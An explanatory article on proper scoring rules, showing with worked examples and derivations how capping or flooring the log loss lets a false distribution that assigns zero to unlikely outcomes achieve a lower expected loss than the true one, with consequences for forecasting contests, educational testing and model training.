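# How capping, bounding or filtering a loss can make a false probability distribution score better than the true one

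## What does it mean for a loss to reward the true distribution?

A loss function for probability forecasts, or scoring rule, is a formula that assigns a penalty to a set of stated probabilities based on the outcome that occurs. Meteorologists use scoring rules to grade weather forecasts, economists to elicit people's beliefs, and engineers to train language models. The standard rules suit these purposes because they give the true probabilities a lower average penalty than any others. Even a limit on the largest single penalty can make some set of false probabilities score better than the true ones.

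By 1950, meteorologists had argued for half a century over how to grade forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) observed that under many grading schemes, forecasters often find it easier to work out how a forecast will affect their score than to work out the weather, so they drift into "hedging" or "playing the system." He proposed a formula under which they would gain nothing by doing so. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit a 1956 paper by John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general condition a score must meet to prevent such hedging.

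### Reports, outcomes and expected loss

Suppose a question has N possible outcomes, called items, such as the words that could come next in a sentence or the candidates in an election. The true distribution p gives each item x the probability p(x) that it occurs. When a human forecaster doesn't know these probabilities, as is usually the case, p stands for the probabilities the forecaster believes. The report q is the distribution that the forecaster submits or that a model has learned. A misreport is any report that differs from p. The loss ℓ(q, x) is the penalty for reporting q when item x occurs.

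The expected loss is the average penalty when items occur with their true probabilities:

ℓ(q; p) = Σ p(x) · ℓ(q, x), with the sum running over all items x.

For a given true distribution p, a minimiser is a report with the lowest expected loss. A loss is proper if p is always a minimiser, and strictly proper if p is always the only one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) reverses the sign, so the forecaster maximises a reward. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) uses "proper" to mean what most others call strictly proper.

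A sensible-looking formula can easily fail to be proper. Neyman imagines paying a weather forecaster, Skylar, an amount equal to the probability that Skylar gave to the weather that arrived. Skylar believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Skylar can expect to earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 by reporting those probabilities honestly, but 0.70 by announcing that sun is certain.

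Other formulas are proper but not strictly proper. The zero-one loss, for example, is 0 if the outcome with the highest reported probability occurs and 1 otherwise. With Skylar's beliefs, the true report has an expected loss of 0.30, but so does reporting that sun is certain, and so does reporting (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Skylar can't lower the expected loss by misreporting, but the loss gives no reason to prefer the true report to these false ones.

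### The log loss

The log loss is −ln q(x), the negative natural logarithm of the probability reported for the item that occurred. The loss is 0 if that probability was 100%, 0.693 if it was 50% and 4.605 if it was 1%. Minimising the average log loss is the same as maximum likelihood, the most common way of fitting a probability distribution to data.

Suppose a favourite, a plausible alternative and a long shot have true probabilities p = (0.70, 0.28, 0.02). The table compares the truthful report, p, with an overconfident misreport, q = (0.80, 0.19, 0.01).

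| Item | True probability | Log loss when reporting p | Log loss when reporting q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.223 |
| Alternative | 0.28 | 1.273 | 1.661 |
| Long shot | 0.02 | 3.912 | 4.605 |
| Expected loss | | 0.684 | 0.713 |

The misreport is worse by 0.029 on average. Every other misreport is worse too, and the proof is short. Subtract the expected loss of the truth from that of the misreport:

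ℓ(q; p) − ℓ(p; p) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ).

The sum on the right is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far q departs from p. If q gives zero to an item that can occur, the divergence is infinite and there is nothing more to prove. Otherwise, use the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Put t = q(x)/p(x) and sum over the items that can occur:

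Σ p(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) ) ≤ Σ p(x) ( q(x)/p(x) − 1 ) = Σ q(x) − 1 ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is minus the KL divergence, so the divergence is never negative. It is zero only if q(x) = p(x) for every item that can occur. Those probabilities add up to 1, so q must then assign zero probability to every other item. The log loss is therefore strictly proper. The true distribution still has an expected loss of 0.684, which is the Shannon entropy of p. This part of the loss comes from the uncertainty of the outcome, and no report can remove it.

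The penalty for a misreport depends on how far it is from the true distribution. One common measure of that distance is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. For the p and q in the table it is ½ (0.10 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.10. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the KL divergence is at least twice the square of this distance, so it must be at least 0.02 here, and it is actually 0.029. *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning* (Haghtalab, Musco and Waggoner, 2019) makes a guarantee of this kind a separate requirement, because strict properness alone would still allow a report far from the truth to have an expected loss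 barely above the optimum.

### The Brier loss

Brier's formula adds up squared errors over all the items:

The Brier loss is Σ ( q(y) − o(y) )², where the sum runs over every item y, and o(y) is 1 for the item that occurred and 0 for the others.

It runs from 0, for certainty in the right item, to 2, for certainty in a wrong one. (Some authors halve it, which changes the scale and leaves the minimiser alone.) Expanding the square and averaging over p gives an expected loss of

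1 − Σ p(y)² + Σ ( q(y) − p(y) )².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero only when q = p, so the Brier loss is also strictly proper. In the running example, the true distribution has an expected Brier loss of 0.431 and the misreport 0.449. Brier gave a similar illustration with ten forecasts and rain on three of the occasions. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would have scored 0.42 by saying 30% every time and 0.44 by saying 20%.

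The log loss is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the item that occurred. It is essentially the only strictly proper loss of that kind (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, 2012). The Brier loss also depends on how the report divided the remaining probability among the items that did not occur, and this can produce rankings that people find unfair. MacKay's *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives the example of a football match that Brazil wins. One forecaster had said 50% win, 30% draw and 20% loss, and another had said 55%, 45% and 0%. The second gave Brazil the better chance and has the lower log loss, 0.60 against 0.69. But the first has the lower Brier loss, 0.38 against 0.405 on the scale above, because the second put all the remaining probability on the draw.

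Locality is also practical. Haghtalab and colleagues point out that when the items are, for instance, all English sentences up to some length, nobody can compute all of q, but we can compute the probability it assigns to the observed sentence.

### Winning by luck

In the table, the misreport has a lower loss than the truth whenever the favourite occurs, which is 70% of the time. Its average loss is still higher, because the difference in loss is much larger in the other 30% of draws, when the truth has the lower loss. A loss is proper if no false distribution has a lower average loss than the true one, even if some have a lower loss on particular outcomes.

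The misreport can still score better by chance over many draws. By a normal approximation, it has the lower total loss about one time in eight after 100 independent draws, and about one time in a hundred after 400. MacKay finds similar odds with the Brier loss. On yes/no questions whose true probability is 50%, a forecaster who is always off by 10 percentage points has a 16% chance of beating one who knows the true probability over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay had won a World Cup prediction tournament of 64 matches at the University of York by a margin of 0.002, but estimates that a convincing margin would have been nearer 0.02 and concludes that the win was probably luck.

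A false distribution can score better than the true one by luck, but this becomes less likely as the number of questions grows. An altered loss can instead give the false distribution a lower expected loss, and then more questions make it more likely to score better.

### Why the minimiser matters

A forecaster whose pay depends on the score wants to minimise the expected loss. If the loss is strictly proper, the best strategy is to report p. If it is not, a forecaster who understands the formula can do better by reporting something else, which will mislead anyone who reads the forecasts. This matters on public forecasting sites. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier loss and Metaculus uses the log loss.

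The argument assumes that the forecaster wants only to minimize expected loss. A prize for first place breaks that assumption, since a player in second place near the end gains by gambling on extreme forecasts. Risk aversion breaks it too. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) cites a calculation in which a forecaster who believes an event is 90% likely, is scored by a quadratic rule, and values points along a quadratic curve instead of a straight line does best by reporting about 64%. In Bickel's own calculations, the distortion is minor in many situations and tends to be smallest under the log loss.

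A trained model can learn a false distribution without anyone intending it to. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss on the data, which approaches the expected loss as the data grow. A model flexible enough to represent the distribution that minimises the expected loss will therefore tend to end up near it. If the loss is strictly proper, that distribution is the true one. Under an improper loss, as Haghtalab and colleagues observe, minimising the expected loss gives a wrong distribution even when the right one is fully known, so more data cannot correct the error. The same reasoning applies to models whose predictions depend on an input, such as the preceding text. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem that a loss identifies the correct distribution for essentially every input if and only if it is strictly proper.

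Real models fall short of this ideal because they have limited capacity and see limited data. Two strictly proper losses can then favour different imperfect models, but training still pushes each model towards the distribution that minimises the expected loss.

### Infinite losses and the usual alterations

The logarithm is awkward because −ln q(x) grows without limit as q(x) shrinks. A probability of one in a million gives a loss of 13.8, and a probability of zero gives an infinite loss. Suppose a forecaster in the running example decides that the long shot is practically impossible and reports (0.72, 0.28, 0). In total variation this report is only 0.02 from the truth, much closer than the earlier misreport. It scores slightly better than the truth when the favourite occurs and the same when the alternative does. But the long shot occurs 2% of the time, and the loss is then infinite, so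 the expected loss is infinite too. After 100 draws there is a 13% chance that the long shot has never appeared and the false report has the lower total loss.

With many items, a test is more likely to miss that a report's expected loss is infinite. Haghtalab and colleagues consider a true distribution that is uniform over N items and a report that is uniform over all but one of them. If N is 50,000 and the test consists of 1,000 draws, the missing item has a 98% chance of not being drawn. In that case the report has a slightly lower average loss than the truth, ln 49,999 against ln 50,000, even though its expected loss is infinite.

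Some people think the infinite penalty is appropriate. MacKay compares it to what happens to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome. The York tournament moved to log scores after 2014, with higher scores being better, and some players who put all their probability on one outcome towards the end finished on minus infinity. Neyman recommends the log rule when the difference between a very low probability and an extremely low one matters.

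The objection to the log loss is mostly practical. If a forecaster gives probability zero to an event that then happens, their average loss is infinite, however good their other thousand forecasts were. A single mislabelled example can do the same to a model's measured loss. Unboundedness also causes difficulties in theory, and *Proper Calibeating* (2026), a mathematical paper on forecasting, leaves the log loss aside for that reason. Even finite penalties can distort a model's fit. Haghtalab and colleagues fitted a simple model of letter sequences to English words mixed with 12% French and German ones. Minimising the log loss made the model fit the foreign words at the expense of common English ones. A second model had a worse log loss (12.26 against 11.25) but fitted the common words better.

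People therefore alter the loss, in four main ways. Capping the loss replaces −ln q(x) with the smaller of −ln q(x) and a fixed limit L. Clipping the report moves the reported probabilities into an allowed range before scoring them, as scikit-learn's Python function *sklearn.metrics.log_loss* does when it raises a zero to a tiny positive number. Substituting a bounded loss replaces the logarithm with a formula that has a finite maximum, such as the Brier loss. Filtering leaves some outcomes, items or examples out of the loss.

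The Brier loss has a finite maximum, yet the true distribution still minimises its expected value. Capping the log loss, however, can move the minimiser towards a distribution that gives an unlikely outcome zero probability, a report that the uncapped loss would penalise infinitely if that outcome occurred.

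## Why does a cap on the log loss reward reporting zero for unlikely outcomes?

A cap of L on the log loss corresponds to a floor of ε = exp(−L) on the reported probability. For example, a floor of 0.01 caps the loss at 4.605, the ordinary log loss for a report of 1%. If the item occurs, reports of 0.5% and zero also receive a loss of 4.605. A forecaster whose report is below the floor can therefore cut it to zero without increasing the loss and move the probability to other items, where it lowers the loss.

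That explains why reporting zero helps for items whose true probability is below the floor. A forecaster can also gain by reporting zero for an item whose true probability is somewhat above the floor, even though reporting that probability truthfully would give a loss below L if the item occurred.

### The running example with a cap

Suppose the favourite, the alternative and the long shot have true probabilities (0.70, 0.28, 0.02), and the floor is 0.01. All three probabilities are above the floor, so the cap doesn't change the truthful report's losses. The table compares the truthful report with (0.714, 0.286, 0), which gives the long shot zero and divides its 2% between the other two items in proportion to their true probabilities.

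| Item | True probability | Capped loss when reporting the truth | Capped loss when reporting (0.714, 0.286, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.336 |
| Alternative | 0.28 | 1.273 | 1.253 |
| Long shot | 0.02 | 3.912 | 4.605 |
| Expected loss | | 0.6843 | 0.6784 |

The false report's average loss is 0.0059 lower than the true report's. The unlikely outcome occurs 2% of the time, and the false report's loss is then 0.693 higher, which adds 0.0139 to its average. In the other 98% of draws, its loss is 0.0202 lower, which subtracts 0.0198. Without the cap, its loss would be infinite when the unlikely outcome occurred, so its average loss would be infinite too.

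The split between the favourite and the alternative doesn't have to be exact. The report (0.72, 0.28, 0) also scores better than the true distribution under the cap, with an expected loss of 0.6785, although its expected loss under the ordinary log loss is infinite.

Over 100 independent draws, (0.714, 0.286, 0) has a lower total loss than the true distribution about 68% of the time. This rises to about 97% over 1,000 draws.

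### Where the threshold lies

The same comparison works for any single unlikely item. Let r be its true probability, and suppose for now that r is at least ε. The misreport assigns this item probability zero and divides every other item's probability by 1 − r, so the total is still 1.

If the unlikely item occurs, which has probability r, the loss rises from ln(1/r) to L. If any other item occurs, which has probability 1 − r, the loss falls by ln(1/(1 − r)), whichever item it is. The expected gain from the misreport is the average saving minus the average extra cost:

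G(r) = r ( ln(1/r) − L ) − (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

The first term is zero or negative, because the truthful report costs at most L. The second term, with its minus sign, is positive.

For small r, the term that reduces the expected loss, −(1 − r) ln(1 − r), is very close to r. The extra expected loss is r(L − ln(1/r)), which equals r ln(r/ε). Reporting zero therefore scores better when ln(r/ε) is below about 1, which means r is below about e·ε, or 2.718 times the floor.

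The exact threshold is slightly lower, because the saving is slightly less than r. Dividing G(r) by r gives

G(r)/r = ln(1/r) − L + 1 − r/2 − r²/6 − …

This expression falls steadily as r rises, so it crosses zero only once. With a floor of 0.01, it crosses at r = 0.0268. Reporting zero then lowers the expected loss by 0.0100 for an item with a true probability of 1%, by 0.0059 at 2% and by 0.0018 at 2.5%. At 3%, reporting zero raises the expected loss by 0.0034.

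The formula changes slightly for an item whose true probability r is below the floor ε. The truthful report already receives the maximum loss L when that item occurs, so reporting zero adds no loss, and the gain is −(1 − r) ln(1 − r), which is always positive. The gain from giving zero to a single item is therefore largest when its true probability equals the floor, and is then roughly ε.

The next table gives the threshold for several floors.

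| Floor ε | Cap L | Threshold | Threshold divided by floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.00027 | 2.72 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.0027 | 2.71 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.0268 | 2.68 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.127 | 2.54 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.239 | 2.39 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.500 | 2.00 |

The cap of 1.39 in the last row is an extreme case. The less likely answer to a yes/no question never has a probability above one half, so with this cap a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the likelier answer as certain, however weak the belief. The report then shows only which answer the forecaster thinks is likelier.

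### Small departures from the truth still cost more

Slightly lowering the probability of an unlikely item still raises the expected loss under the cap. In the running example, if the forecaster lowers the long shot from 2% to 1% and keeps the other two items in proportion, the expected loss rises from 0.6843 to 0.6883, exactly as it would without a cap. Below 1% the cap applies, and each further reduction lowers the expected loss. At about 0.6% it equals the expected loss from reporting the true distribution, and at zero it falls to 0.6784.

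The true distribution is therefore a local minimum of the expected loss, but the global minimum is some distance away. Testing the formula with only small changes to the true probabilities would not reveal the problem.

The same shape matters when a model learns by gradient descent, which adjusts its parameters in small steps that lower the loss. A model already close to the truth may stay there, since every small step away raises the expected loss. But if a model starts with an item's probability below the floor, the loss when that item occurs is L, and a small change to the report leaves it at L, so the example doesn't push the probability up. When other items occur, they push it down. In the running example, if a model started by giving the long shot a probability of 0.5%, that probability would tend to drift towards zero, even though the true figure is 2%.

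### Several unlikely items

When there are many items, a simple procedure gives the best report. It goes through the items from the smallest true probability to the largest, dividing each item's probability by the remaining total, which starts at 1. If the result is below the threshold, the item gets zero and its true probability is subtracted from the total. The procedure stops at the first item whose result is at or above the threshold. Each surviving item is then reported as its true probability divided by the remaining total. The dropped mass is the total true probability of the items given zero.

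Suppose six items, A to F, have true probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.04, 0.025 and 0.015, and the floor is again 0.01.

| Items given zero | Dropped mass | Share of the next smallest item | Expected capped loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0150 | 1.2462 |
| F | 0.015 | 0.0254 | 1.2374 |
| E and F | 0.040 | 0.0417 | 1.2360 |
| D, E and F | 0.080 | 0.1304 | 1.2539 |

The shares of F and E are below 0.0268, so the procedure sets both to zero. D's share is 0.0417, so the procedure stops there, and the best report is (0.521, 0.3125, 0.125, 0.042, 0, 0). A is still five-thirds as likely as B, as in the true distribution. The report is accurate about the relative chances of the four remaining items and wrong only in treating E and F as impossible.

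An item just below the threshold can stay in the report if smaller items are removed first. If E had a true probability of 0.0265, with A slightly lower to compensate, E would be a candidate for zero on its own. But removing F leaves a total of 0.985, and E's share of that is 0.0269, which is just high enough to keep it.

### Why the procedure finds the best report

A procedure that looks at one item at a time can't miss a better combination here, though it might in other problems. The reason is easiest to see by describing the cap in another way. Suppose the forecaster may choose, for each item, whether to receive the ordinary log loss or a fixed loss of L if that item occurs. The forecaster would always choose the smaller of the two, which is the capped loss. Minimising the capped loss is therefore the same as choosing which items get the fixed loss and then finding the best report for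 that choice.

Once we have chosen which items receive the capped loss, the best report is easy to find. Those items should get zero, because giving them any probability would leave less for the others without reducing the loss. The remaining items are scored by the ordinary log loss, which is strictly proper, so they should get probabilities in proportion to their true ones.

In the report with the lowest expected loss, the items given zero must be the least likely ones. Suppose a report gave zero to an item with a true probability of 4%, and gave an item with a true probability of 3% a probability high enough to keep its loss below the cap. Swapping the two reported probabilities would lower the expected loss, because the larger, capped loss would then apply to the less likely item.

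The only remaining question is how many items to drop. Let M be the true probability that remains after some items have been dropped, and let s be the next item's share of M. If an item already dropped occurs, the loss is L whatever the forecaster does next. With probability M, one of the other items occurs, and among those, the choice of whether to drop the next item is the single-item problem with s in place of r. Dropping it therefore changes the expected loss by −M × G(s), which is an improvement only if s is below the threshold.

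The shares rise at every step because each item in the sorted list is at least as likely as the one before it and is compared with a smaller total. Once one share reaches the threshold, all later shares are above it. The expected loss therefore falls until the stopping point and rises with each item dropped after it, as in the table, so continuing down the list cannot give a lower value.

### When the truth remains the minimiser

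The true distribution minimises the expected capped log loss whenever every item that can occur has a true probability at or above the threshold. If all of those probabilities are strictly above the threshold, the true distribution is the only minimiser. For example, a forecaster who believes the probabilities are (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) has no reason to misreport them when the threshold is 0.01.

Whether the cap rewards a false report depends on the smallest probability. In the running example, the favourite's 70% is far above the threshold, but its best report is still 71.4%, because reporting zero for the long shot leaves its 2% to divide among the other outcomes.

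This condition becomes harder to meet as the number of items grows. With a floor of 0.01, the true distribution can't be the minimiser when 38 or more items can occur, because the least likely of them has a probability of at most 1/38, or 0.0263, which is below the threshold. With many thousands of items, the total shift can be far larger than in these examples.

A loss is proper only if reporting the true distribution minimises the expected loss, whatever that distribution is. However high the cap, some distributions have an outcome with a probability below the threshold, so the capped log loss is improper at any finite cap. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *ALPHABET*, which trains a language model to forecast events, that the ideal log score is proper but a version with a floor under the probabilities is not exactly proper over all distributions. Lowering the floor narrows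 the affected range but does not remove it.

### Truncated log scores in educational testing

Educational psychologists were using capped log scores by the 1960s, in what they called confidence testing or probability testing. On such a test, a student divides 100% among the answers to a multiple-choice question instead of picking one. The score, where higher is better, depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. The psychologists called a proper score "reproducing" because the student's best response reproduces the student's beliefs.

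*A computer program for administering and scoring confidence tests* (Rippey, 1986) describes an Apple II program that awarded 50 log₁₀(3P) + 76 points, where P is the probability given to the correct answer. The program limited P to between 0.01 and 0.99. Rippey noted that the score was "not strictly reproducing" but was reproducing for probabilities between 0.027 and 0.973, and credited this range to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill.

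The article gives no derivation, but its numbers agree with the threshold above. Multiplying a log score by a constant or adding points to it doesn't change which report is best, so a floor of 0.01 gives a threshold of 0.0268, or about 0.027, on any scale. The upper figure follows from the lower one, because on a question with two answers, a belief above 0.973 in one leaves less than 0.027 for the other. With three or more answers, every probability has to be above the lower limit. Both figures come from a cap at the low end alone. A ceiling at 0.99 changes the calculation, since a student who reports certainty no longer gets the full benefit.

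Rippey called the deviation negligible, which was reasonable for that program. On its scale of about 100 points, giving zero to one unlikely answer could raise a student's expected score by at most 0.22 of a point, and the ceiling can only reduce that gain. The program also accepted probabilities only in steps of 0.1, so a student who thought an answer had a 2% chance had to enter either 0 or 0.1. On a two-answer question, entering 0 gave the better expected score for beliefs below about 4%, close to the 5% cutoff for ordinary rounding.

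However, a small gain in points can still come with a large error in a probability. A student free to report any number would report 0% for an outcome they believed had a 2% chance, to gain about an eighth of a point. This would mislead a teacher who wanted to know what the student believed.

Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys (1978), in *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items*, adopted the 1966 truncated score without mentioning the exception. They wrote that examinees would maximise their expected score only by giving honest probabilities, which is false for a student who thinks an answer has a 2% chance of being right.

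The error probably did little harm in their main experiment, because of how they controlled what the students knew. They gave 507 students fact sheets on obscure subjects such as Kentucky rifles, each with enough information to rule out one, two, three or four of the five answers to a question. Of these students, 169 answered with probabilities and received the truncated score. A student in that group who used the sheet correctly and knew nothing else about the subject would give zero to the answers it ruled out and split the probability equally among the others. The honest probabilities were therefore 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 or 1, none of which lies between zero and the threshold.

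Researchers at the RAND Corporation avoided the infinite penalty in another way, by keeping the logarithmic score but forbidding students to enter a probability below 0.01. Shuford and Brown (1974) proposed this in *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement*, and Sibley (1974) implemented it for questions with three answers in *A Prototype Computer Program for Interactive Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement*. The student picked a point in a triangle on a graphics screen, where each point stood for one way of dividing the probability among the answers. The screen showed the score the student would get for each answer if it were correct. The scores ran from 24 down to −76.

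Forbidding reports below 1% has a different effect from capping the score. The log score itself is unchanged, so a student whose probabilities are all at least 1% still does best to report them honestly. A student who gives an answer a 2% chance reports 2%, and one who gives it a 0.1% chance has to report 1%, whereas both would do best to report zero under the capped score. Shuford and Brown accepted some loss of accuracy in measuring very small probabilities, and suggested a much lower limit where those mattered.

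## How far can a cap move the probabilities of individual items?

With three items and a floor of 0.01, the best report under the capped log loss moved 2% of the probability, and with six items it moved 4%. With thousands of items, it can move nearly all the probability, sometimes while barely improving the expected loss.

### Measuring the change

Let D be the dropped mass, the total true probability of the items given zero. The best report multiplies each surviving item's true probability by 1/(1 − D). The multiplier is 1.11 when D is 10%, 2 when D is 50% and 10 when D is 90%.

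In the six-item example, the best report dropped the last two items, so D is 0.04 and the multiplier is 1/0.96, or 1.042. The probabilities of the four remaining items rise by 0.0208, 0.0125, 0.0050 and 0.0017, a total of 0.04, and those of the two dropped items fall by the same total. The total variation distance is half the sum of all these changes, ½ (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.04. The distance between the truth and the best report always equals D, because the remaining items gain exactly what the dropped items lose.

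D is also the largest error in the reported probability of any event. The error is this large for the event that one of the dropped items occurs, which has a true probability of D and a reported probability of zero.

Madani derived the same multiplier in *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners* (2024) while looking for a way to compare algorithms that predict the next item in a stream, such as the next Unix command a user will type. New items kept appearing in these streams, which made the ordinary log loss infinite, so Madani capped it. Madani considers separately how far the true distribution's loss is from the lowest possible loss and how far the best report is from the true distribution. The second matters more for comparing algorithms, because with enough data the comparison favours whichever algorithm comes closest to the best report.

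### A bound on the dropped mass

An item gets zero only if its share of the remaining probability is below the threshold, which is slightly less than e·ε. The remaining probability is never more than 1, so the item's true probability must be below e·ε as well. There are only N items, so

D ≤ N · e · ε.

If N·e·ε is far below 1, the cap changes the probabilities very little. For a question with ten possible outcomes, a floor of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.027, so the best report misstates the probability of any event by at most 2.7 percentage points. With 50,000 items, guaranteeing that D stays below 1% requires a floor of about 0.00000007, which is equivalent to a cap of 16.4.

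If N·e·ε is above 1, the bound guarantees nothing, and the damage depends on how the true distribution spreads its probability. Two other limits then help:

- D can't exceed the total true probability of the items below the threshold. If one item has a true probability of 99%, D is at most 1%, however many other items there are.
- D can't be less than the true probability that lies outside the most likely 1/threshold items. Every survivor's reported probability is at or above the threshold, so only that many can fit. With a floor of 0.001, at most 368 items can survive.

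### Equally likely items

Suppose 10,000 items are equally likely and the floor is 0.001. Each item has a true probability of 0.0001, which is below the floor, so the truthful report gets the maximum loss of 6.908 whichever item occurs. Every other report that keeps all 10,000 probabilities below 0.001 gets the same loss.

The best report gives each of 368 items a probability of 1/368, or 0.27%, which is 27 times its true probability. The outcome is one of these items 3.68% of the time, and the loss is then ln 368 = 5.908. Otherwise the loss is 6.908, which is always the loss for the true distribution. The expected loss is therefore lower than the true distribution's by 0.0368 × 1.000 = 0.037, at 6.871, while the report's distance from the truth is 1 − 0.0368 = 0.963.

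This false report never scores worse than the true distribution on any draw. After 100 draws, it has a 98% chance of being ahead, and otherwise the two are tied.

Any 368 items do equally well, so two forecasters who both know that the items are equally likely could submit best-scoring reports with no items in common. A reader would learn nothing from either report about which items are likelier. A forecaster can even score better than the truth by declaring any one item certain. This lowers the loss by 6.908 once in 10,000 draws, or 0.0007 per draw on average, although the report's distance from the truth is 0.9999. As Madani points out, a report can be further from the truth than the minimiser is and still score better than the truth.

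The next table keeps the floor at 0.001 and changes the number of equally likely items.

| Number of items | Dropped mass D | Multiplier for survivors | Expected loss of the truth | Expected loss of the best report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 368 | 0 | 1 | 5.908 | 5.908 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 2.7 | 6.908 | 6.540 | 0.368 |
| 10,000 | 0.963 | 27 | 6.908 | 6.871 | 0.037 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9996 | 2,717 | 6.9078 | 6.9074 | 0.0004 |

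With 1,000 items, each true probability is exactly at the floor, so the cap doesn't change the truthful report's loss. But the best report still drops 63% of the probability. This is close to the worst case when no true probability is below the floor. Madani proved that in such cases, with a floor of 0.01, the multiplier is at most about 3.1. Using the exact threshold in Madani's formula lowers that bound to 2.76, which corresponds to dropping 64% of the probability.

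When true probabilities can be below the floor, the multiplier has no limit. As the number of items grows, the best report still covers only 368 of them, and those 368 hold a shrinking share of the true probability.

### Why a small gain can hide a large change

From 1,000 items onward, the difference in expected loss shrinks while the distance grows. The reason is that the best report saves only when a survivor occurs, which happens with probability 1 − D. The saving is then at most ln(1/(1 − D)), because the report multiplies the survivor's probability by 1/(1 − D). Dropped items never save anything. So

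reduction in expected loss ≤ (1 − D) · ln( 1/(1 − D) ).

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 1/e, or 0.368, when D is 0.632, so no cap on any distribution lets a false report beat the truth by more than 0.368. As D approaches 1, the right-hand side falls towards zero because the surviving items hardly ever occur.

Pinsker's inequality implies that, under the ordinary log loss, a report whose expected loss is within 0.037 of the truth's is at most 0.136 from the truth in total variation. With the cap, a false report can be 0.963 from the truth and still have an expected loss 0.037 lower than the truth's.

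A score can therefore be "approximately" proper or truthful in two senses. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) call a forecaster approximately truthful if the reports are close to the forecaster's beliefs. They note that this is stronger than the usual definition, which requires only that honest reporting earns nearly the best possible payoff. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) uses the weaker sense, comparing an honest forecaster's expected error with a strategic forecaster's. With 10,000 equally likely items, the true distribution's expected capped loss is only 0.5% above the minimum, so the capped log loss would pass a loose test of the weaker kind even though the report that minimizes it is almost entirely wrong.

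Some scoring schemes do have guarantees of the stronger kind. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) analyses a contest that adds random noise to the scores before picking a winner. With enough noise, a forecaster whose report is more than a chosen distance γ from their belief would have a better chance of winning with a report slightly closer to it, whatever the other contestants do. The noise parameter is 4/γ, so halving γ doubles the noise.

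A limit on how far each probability can move is weak protection when one question has many items. In the 10,000-item example, no item's probability changes by more than 0.0026, but thousands of these small changes add up to cause the damage.

Allowing only calibrated reports can also prevent a false distribution from scoring better than the truth. A report is calibrated if the items it gives any particular probability have that true probability on average. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, among calibrated reports, the truth minimises any local loss that is a concave function of 1/q(x). The capped log loss has this form, so no calibrated report can beat the truth under it, though some can tie. The best report overall is not calibrated, because the items it gives zero probability have a positive true probability.

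### Probabilities that fall with rank

Equally likely items are an extreme case. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which a word's probability is proportional to 1/rank, so the tenth most common word is a tenth as likely as the most common one.

With 50,000 items, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50,000 is 11.397. The top item therefore has a true probability of 1/11.397, or 8.8%, and the last has 0.00018%.

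H(k) is the same sum stopped at rank k. If only the top k items are kept, the least likely of them has a reported probability of 1/(k · H(k)), which must be at least the threshold. With a floor of 0.001, the threshold is 1/368.4, so k · H(k) can be at most 368.4. This product is 75 × 4.901 = 367.6 for k = 75 and 373.5 for k = 76, so 75 items are kept. The dropped items have a total true probability of 1 − 4.901/11.397 = 0.570.

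| Floor ε | N·e·ε | Surviving items | Dropped mass D | Top item's reported probability (true: 8.8%) | Expected loss of the truth | Expected loss of the best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 136 | 75 | 0.570 | 20.4% | 5.796 | 5.435 |
| 0.0001 | 13.6 | 536 | 0.398 | 14.6% | 6.846 | 6.551 |
| 0.00001 | 1.36 | 4,131 | 0.219 | 11.2% | 7.430 | 7.262 |
| 0.000001 | 0.136 | about 33,460 | 0.035 | 9.1% | 7.563 | 7.555 |

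With the highest floor, the best report more than doubles the top item's probability and gives zero probability to every item beyond rank 75, although those items together occur 57% of the time. The items at ranks 75 and 76 have nearly the same true probability, 0.117% and 0.115%, but the report gives the first 0.272% and the second zero. The gain here is 0.362, close to the maximum of 0.368.

The lowest floor is below every true probability, so the truthful report never reaches the cap. The best report still assigns zero probability to about 16,500 items, a third of the total, and lowers the expected loss by only 0.008. Those items are so unlikely that its distance from the true distribution is only 0.035.

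### What this means for rare events

Even when the total variation distance is small, the error can matter a lot to someone who cares about one of the dropped items. Suppose a disaster has a true probability of 0.2% and the floor is 0.001. Reporting zero lowers the expected loss by 0.0006 and moves the distribution by only 0.002 in total variation. But if the disaster would cost $10 million, its expected cost is $20,000, and someone who relies on the report would estimate it at zero. Readers also can't tell a one-in-400 risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, because both are reported as zero.

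Madani judges errors by ratio for this reason. Reporting 1% for an event with a probability of 5% can be worse than reporting 50% for an event with a probability of 55%, even though the second error is larger in percentage points. By that standard, reporting zero for anything that can happen is always a failure.

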